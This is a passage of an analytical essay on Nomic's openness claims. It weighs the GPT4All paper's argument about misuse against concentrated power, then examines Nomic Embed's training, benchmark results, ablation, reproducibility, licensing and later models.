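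Anand and colleagues themselves acknowledge in the November 2023 paper that "unfiltered" models like GPT4All could help malicious users produce dangerous material, such as instructions for building bioweapons. They weigh this risk against the danger of leaving the technology to a few "increasingly secretive research groups", a version of the founders' warning about concentrated power.

Their comparison of the two risks is garbled. Taken literally, it weighs misuse against "the risk of focusing on the benefits" of language models. They evidently meant that concentrating the technology in a few hands is a much greater risk than misuse, because they conclude by preferring to make it "as widely available as possible."

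They give no evidence for this ranking, and the two risks are hard to compare. Concentrated power may build up over years, and governments can try to reverse it, whereas a single successful biological attack could kill many people at once. A distributor could also avoid an all-or-nothing choice by offering most models and leaving out the few that would give an attacker real help.

Nomic could have made a stronger argument about its own role. By late 2023 it was mostly distributing models that other organizations had already published. A skilled attacker could get those models without GPT4All, so the application's contribution was convenience, which mattered more to ordinary users than to anyone capable of making a weapon.

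The models of the time were also weak. The best available through GPT4All in August 2023 averaged 70.0 on the seven reasoning tests, compared with 75.7 for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older and weaker than GPT-4. These tests don't measure dangerous knowledge, but a model that did poorly on common-sense questions was unlikely to be much help with a bioweapon. That made wide release easier to defend in 2023, but it doesn't settle whether wide release is defensible for the far stronger models people can download now. The paper gives no level of capability at which its conclusion would change.

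## Nomic Embed as a test of full openness

Nomic built all its chatbots on base models that others had trained. For Nomic Embed, released in February 2024, it trained its own model from scratch and published material from every stage. The model is also small, with 137 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as LLaMA 7B. It is therefore the fairest test of whether Nomic could meet the standard it had set for others.

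### Three stages of training

Nussbaum and colleagues started with an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't write it. They adapted the design of BERT, an older Google model, to accept longer passages. They cut BooksCorpus and a 2023 copy of Wikipedia into stretches of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), hid 30% of the tokens, and trained the encoder to guess them. Training took about four days. Nomic published the resulting weights, so other developers can skip this stage.

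The second stage, contrastive training, teaches the encoder to judge whether two passages are related, because learning to fill in missing words does not make it good at this. The training uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. The team collected 470 million pairs from 29 public datasets and kept about 235 million after filtering. Reddit supplied 28% of those, scientific papers 24%, a collection of automatically generated questions 23%, and Amazon reviews 16%.

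The training program handles 16,384 pairs at a time. It compares the first text of each pair, the query $q_i$, with the second text of every pair in the batch, and computes an error:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{s(q_i,d_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q_i,d_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between two embeddings, $d_i$ is the text that belongs with the query, $n$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the right text. If the model can't tell the texts apart, each gets 1/16,384 of the score and the error is about 9.7. If the right text gets nearly all of the score, the error is close to zero. Lowering the error makes the embeddings of matching texts more similar and those of mismatched texts less similar.

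All the pairs in a batch come from the same source. Otherwise the model could match a Reddit title to its post just because both looked like Reddit. This stage took three and a half days.

The last stage, fine-tuning, took an hour and used a smaller, more carefully labeled dataset. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, Nomic lists 1.7 million rows in ten parts, the largest being 486,000 rows from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. For the search datasets, the team gave the model "hard negatives", passages that resemble the answer to a question but don't answer it. These teach it finer distinctions than random wrong answers would.

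The three stages take about seven and a half days in total on one server with eight Nvidia H100 processors, an amount of computing that a university laboratory could afford. Nussbaum and colleagues round the time down to a week.

### The 2024 scores

Nussbaum and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's on three benchmarks. MTEB averages results on 56 datasets, mostly of short texts, while LoCo and Jina's benchmark use long documents. Higher scores are better on all three.

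| Model | MTEB | LoCo | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed | 62.39 | 85.53 | 54.16 |
| Nomic Embed, ablated | 61.36 | 86.89 | 53.53 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 60.99 | 52.70 | 55.25 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 82.4 | 58.21 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 64.59 | 79.4 | 58.69 |

Nomic announced that its model outperformed ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small "on both short and long context tasks." Later in the post, it acknowledged that the model scored lower than both on Jina's benchmark, so the claim about long texts depended on LoCo.

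The LoCo result is less decisive than it looks from the averages, because nearly all of Nomic Embed's lead over text-embedding-3-small came from one of the benchmark's five datasets. On that dataset, which consists of meeting transcripts, Nomic Embed scored 44.2 and OpenAI's model scored 27.4. On the other four, the two models were within about a point of each other, with OpenAI's ahead on two. Nomic Embed's lead over ada-002 was much broader.

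Nomic Embed also competed with free models of about the same size. BGE-base scored 63.6 on MTEB and GTE-base scored 62.4, but neither could take in more than 512 tokens. Nomic trained its model on passages of up to 2,048 tokens and used a mathematical adjustment to extend the limit to 8,192 when the model was in use. A developer who wanted the highest score on short texts had little reason to choose Nomic Embed, but one who needed both long inputs and published training data had no comparable alternative.

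These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, open-weight embedding models compete with the best commercial ones. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, for example, ranks second of 93 models in *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese.

### What the ablated model reveals

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove one ingredient and measure the effect. The team trained a second version of the model without the fine-tuning examples from FEVER, HotpotQA and MEDI. The first two matter most for judging the benchmark score because MTEB includes tests based on both. Nomic had trained the original model on other questions from these datasets, though not on the test questions themselves. A model trained this way may do better on the benchmark than on a customer's documents.

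Without the three sources, the model's MTEB score fell from 62.39 to 61.36. This turned a 0.13-point lead over text-embedding-3-small into a 0.90-point deficit, though the model still beat ada-002. On LoCo, the ablated model did better than the full one, so the extra data had not improved performance on both benchmarks.

This doesn't show that OpenAI's model was better. OpenAI may have trained on the same datasets, in which case the full version of Nomic Embed is the fairer comparison. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because the company did not disclose its training data. Nussbaum and colleagues note that BGE-base and GTE-base also trained on data from these benchmarks, so Nomic was following common practice.

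Because Nomic disclosed its training data, outsiders can ask how much of a score comes from training on similar questions, and they can check Nomic's answer with little computing time. The published fine-tuning data is already divided by source, and the three sources account for about 665,000 of its 1.7 million rows. Nomic also released the weights from just before fine-tuning. A skeptic could fine-tune those weights without the rows from the three sources in about an hour on a server like Nomic's.

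Nomic was less forthcoming in presenting the ablated model's results. The model has its own page on Hugging Face, but the comparison table there lists the full model's score of 62.39 instead of the ablated model's 61.36.

### How reproducible it is

A model is reproducible if other people can repeat its training from the published material and get a model that performs about the same. To do that, they first need the data. In February 2024, they had to create an account for Atlas, Nomic's mapping product, and use access keys to download the training pairs from Nomic's storage. Anyone who registered could get the data, but Nomic could have withdrawn the keys.

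Access has since become easier. Chaffin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2026) chose Nomic's datasets for *ColBERT-Zero* partly because they were "easily accessible" through Hugging Face. Researchers can now get the data without going through Nomic, which has moved on to construction software.

People can get the data, but their right to use it is less clear. In the abstract of their paper, Nussbaum and colleagues release the code and weights under Apache 2.0, a license that permits almost any use, but name no license for the data. Much of the data is text by Reddit users and Amazon reviewers, which Nomic published even though it could not simply grant the rights to other people's writing. The same difficulty divided the contributors to the Open Source Initiative's definition.

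The team's use of GTE-base to filter the pairs is a further limit, because GTE-base's developers did not release its training data. In a sample of a million pairs, the team kept a pair only if GTE-base ranked the matching text among the two most similar to the query. They also used GTE-base to find hard negatives for fine-tuning. The unreleased data therefore influenced which texts Nomic Embed learned to match and which it learned to tell apart.

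This hardly affects reproducibility, since anyone repeating the training can start from the filtered pairs and negatives that Nomic published. The filter is still hard to audit, but the original datasets are public, so a determined researcher could filter them again with a different model and see how much the result changed.

Nobody outside Nomic appears to have published a like-for-like retraining of the model. The closest is ModernBERT-embed, which Chaffin and colleagues attribute to Nomic and which trains a newer encoder on the same data. It averaged 52.9 on BEIR, a set of 15 search datasets, compared with 52.8 for the original model. The agreement is encouraging, but the team was not independent and the encoder was different.

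Other researchers have built on the release. Chaffin and colleagues studied a type of model called ColBERT, which stores a list of numbers for every token in a passage, while an ordinary embedding model stores one list for the whole passage. Developers usually make a ColBERT model by converting a finished ordinary model in a short final step. Chaffin and colleagues asked whether using the ColBERT design from the start of contrastive training would be better.

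The researchers needed two models that differed only in when they became ColBERT models, and Nomic's release made that possible. ModernBERT-embed, converted to ColBERT at the end of training, scored 54.09 on BEIR. A model with the same encoder and data, but trained as a ColBERT model throughout, scored 55.43. As a compromise, the researchers also trained a model starting from the half-trained version of ModernBERT-embed, which scored 55.12 and took 40 processor-hours, compared with 408 for the full training. They could not have run either of the last two experiments with only the finished weights.

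Their results are also unfavorable to open data. An ordinary model built on the same encoder, but trained on GTE's unreleased data, scored 55.33, more than two points above ModernBERT-embed. Chaffin and colleagues conclude that GTE's data is better. Their own model beat the GTE-trained one by only 0.1 points, too little to mean much, even though its design stores far more information about each passage.

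That gap may not be permanent. LightOn's *mDenseOn with the mLateOn* describes closed training data as "the real bottleneck" for such models and argues that carefully chosen open data can close the gap. Chaffin works at LightOn, so this is not a separate opinion, but the company has since produced some evidence for the claim. In LightOn's *The Retriever You Actually Need* (2026), DenseOn, an ordinary embedding model with 149 million weights, scores 56.20 on BEIR.

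Takehi, Clavié and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them*, reused even more of Nomic's work. They trained with Nomic's code, and 172.8 million of the 197 million rows in their contrastive stage came from the Nomic Embed data. Their two models, with 17 million and 32 million weights, are small enough to run on almost any device. So Nomic's openness helped others make better tools for local use, though nobody seems to have used it to check the original result.

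### Later models

Two weeks after the first version, Nomic released version 1.5, which lets users shorten each embedding. Nomic reports that the model scores 62.28 on MTEB with all 768 numbers and 61.04 with only the first 256, so users can cut storage by two thirds and lose about 1.2 points.

Nomic's *Research & Publications* defines "truly open" as "open data, weights, and code". The company's next major release, Embed Vision in June 2024, did not meet that definition. It turns images into embeddings that people can compare with those of Nomic's text models, so a typed description can find a matching photograph. Nomic called it "fully replicable" and published the training code and instructions, but not the training images.

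Nomic trained the model on about 1.5 billion captioned images, downloaded from the web using a dataset called DFN-2B. Anyone following the instructions would have to download the images again, and would probably get a somewhat different collection because pages disappear. They could still produce a similar model, but they couldn't inspect the exact data Nomic used.

The license was also more restrictive, allowing only non-commercial use of the weights. Nomic said this would help it keep producing good models. Willison, in *The Super Effectiveness of Pokémon Embeddings Using Only Raw JSON and Images*, regretted the change from the text models' Apache license and noted that commercial users would have to go through Nomic's paid service. At the time, Nomic said it intended to move older models to Apache 2.0 as it released newer ones. It did so for this model and later added a line about the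 new license to the announcement.

With Embed Text v2, a multilingual model from February 2025, Nomic again promised to release everything, including the code and the data for both contrastive training and fine-tuning. In the abstract of the accompanying paper, *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models*, Nussbaum and Duderstadt (2025) say they release "all code, models, and evaluation data" to make the training reproducible. Evaluation data is only useful for testing a finished model, so it would not let anyone repeat the training. But a table on the next page lists both sets of training data as released, so the wording in the abstract is probably a mistake.

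The new model also depended more on other people's work. Nussbaum and Duderstadt adapted XLM-RoBERTa, an existing multilingual encoder, instead of training one from scratch. They filtered most of the 1.6 billion pairs with a small model from the multilingual E5 family, whose larger members they list as having released neither data nor code. Reusing existing models is a sensible way to save money, but each one adds a part of the new model's history that auditors may be unable to examine.

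Version 2 scored 65.8 on MIRACL, a multilingual search benchmark, against 59.9 to 63.4 for three models of similar size. Nussbaum and Duderstadt write that it also beat models in its class in English, but in their own table it scored 52.9 on BEIR, below the 55.4 of Snowflake's Arctic Embed v2 Base.

Nomic came closest to full openness in its work on code search. With researchers at the University of Illinois, it built CoRNStack, an open dataset that pairs code with descriptions of what it does. In March 2025, Nomic used the dataset to train Nomic Embed Code, a model with 7 billion weights. Nomic called the model "truly open source" and said that its data, code and weights were all available. Takehi and colleagues drew 20 million rows from CoRNStack.

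Nomic also claimed state-of-the-art performance for the model on a test covering six programming languages. Compared with its main competitor, the commercial model Voyage Code 3, it was ahead in Python, PHP and Go, level in Java, and behind in Ruby and JavaScript. Voyage's average was about half a point higher, but coming that close is still a good result for a model with published training data.

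The code model is open but not easy to run. Willison (2025), in *7 posts tagged “nomic”*, found that it took up 26.35 GB, more memory than many laptops have. He instead tried CodeRankEmbed, an earlier model from the same project that takes up about 522 MB.

Nomic's multimodal models, which handle pages containing both text and images, have the same problem as GPT4All because the company built them on Qwen2.5-VL, which Alibaba released without its training data. As embedding models have grown, starting from a large company's model has become more attractive to small developers, but those who do so give up the end-to-end auditability that Nomic advertised in 2024.

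### The paid service and the free weights

Nomic sold access to the first model from the day of its release. Customers could send their text to a hosted service, with the first million tokens free, or rent a dedicated server through Amazon. Nomic asked people who wanted a hosted version to use its own service, so that the income could support more open-source work.

The free weights have a practical advantage even for someone with no concerns about privacy. Embeddings from two different models are generally not comparable, because each model represents meaning differently. A library that has embedded a million documents must therefore use the same model for every new search. If the provider withdraws that model, the library has to embed every document again with another. Willison made this point in March 2024, calling Nomic's models "a great long-term commitment" because people could run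 them locally and nobody could retire them. His argument requires only the weights, so it applies equally to models whose developers keep their data secret.

Running the first model locally required some trust in Nomic. Its design was nonstandard, so the software that loaded it had to run extra code that came with the model. Willison added a setting to his own tool that lets users permit this. They can read the code before agreeing, but most people probably don't.
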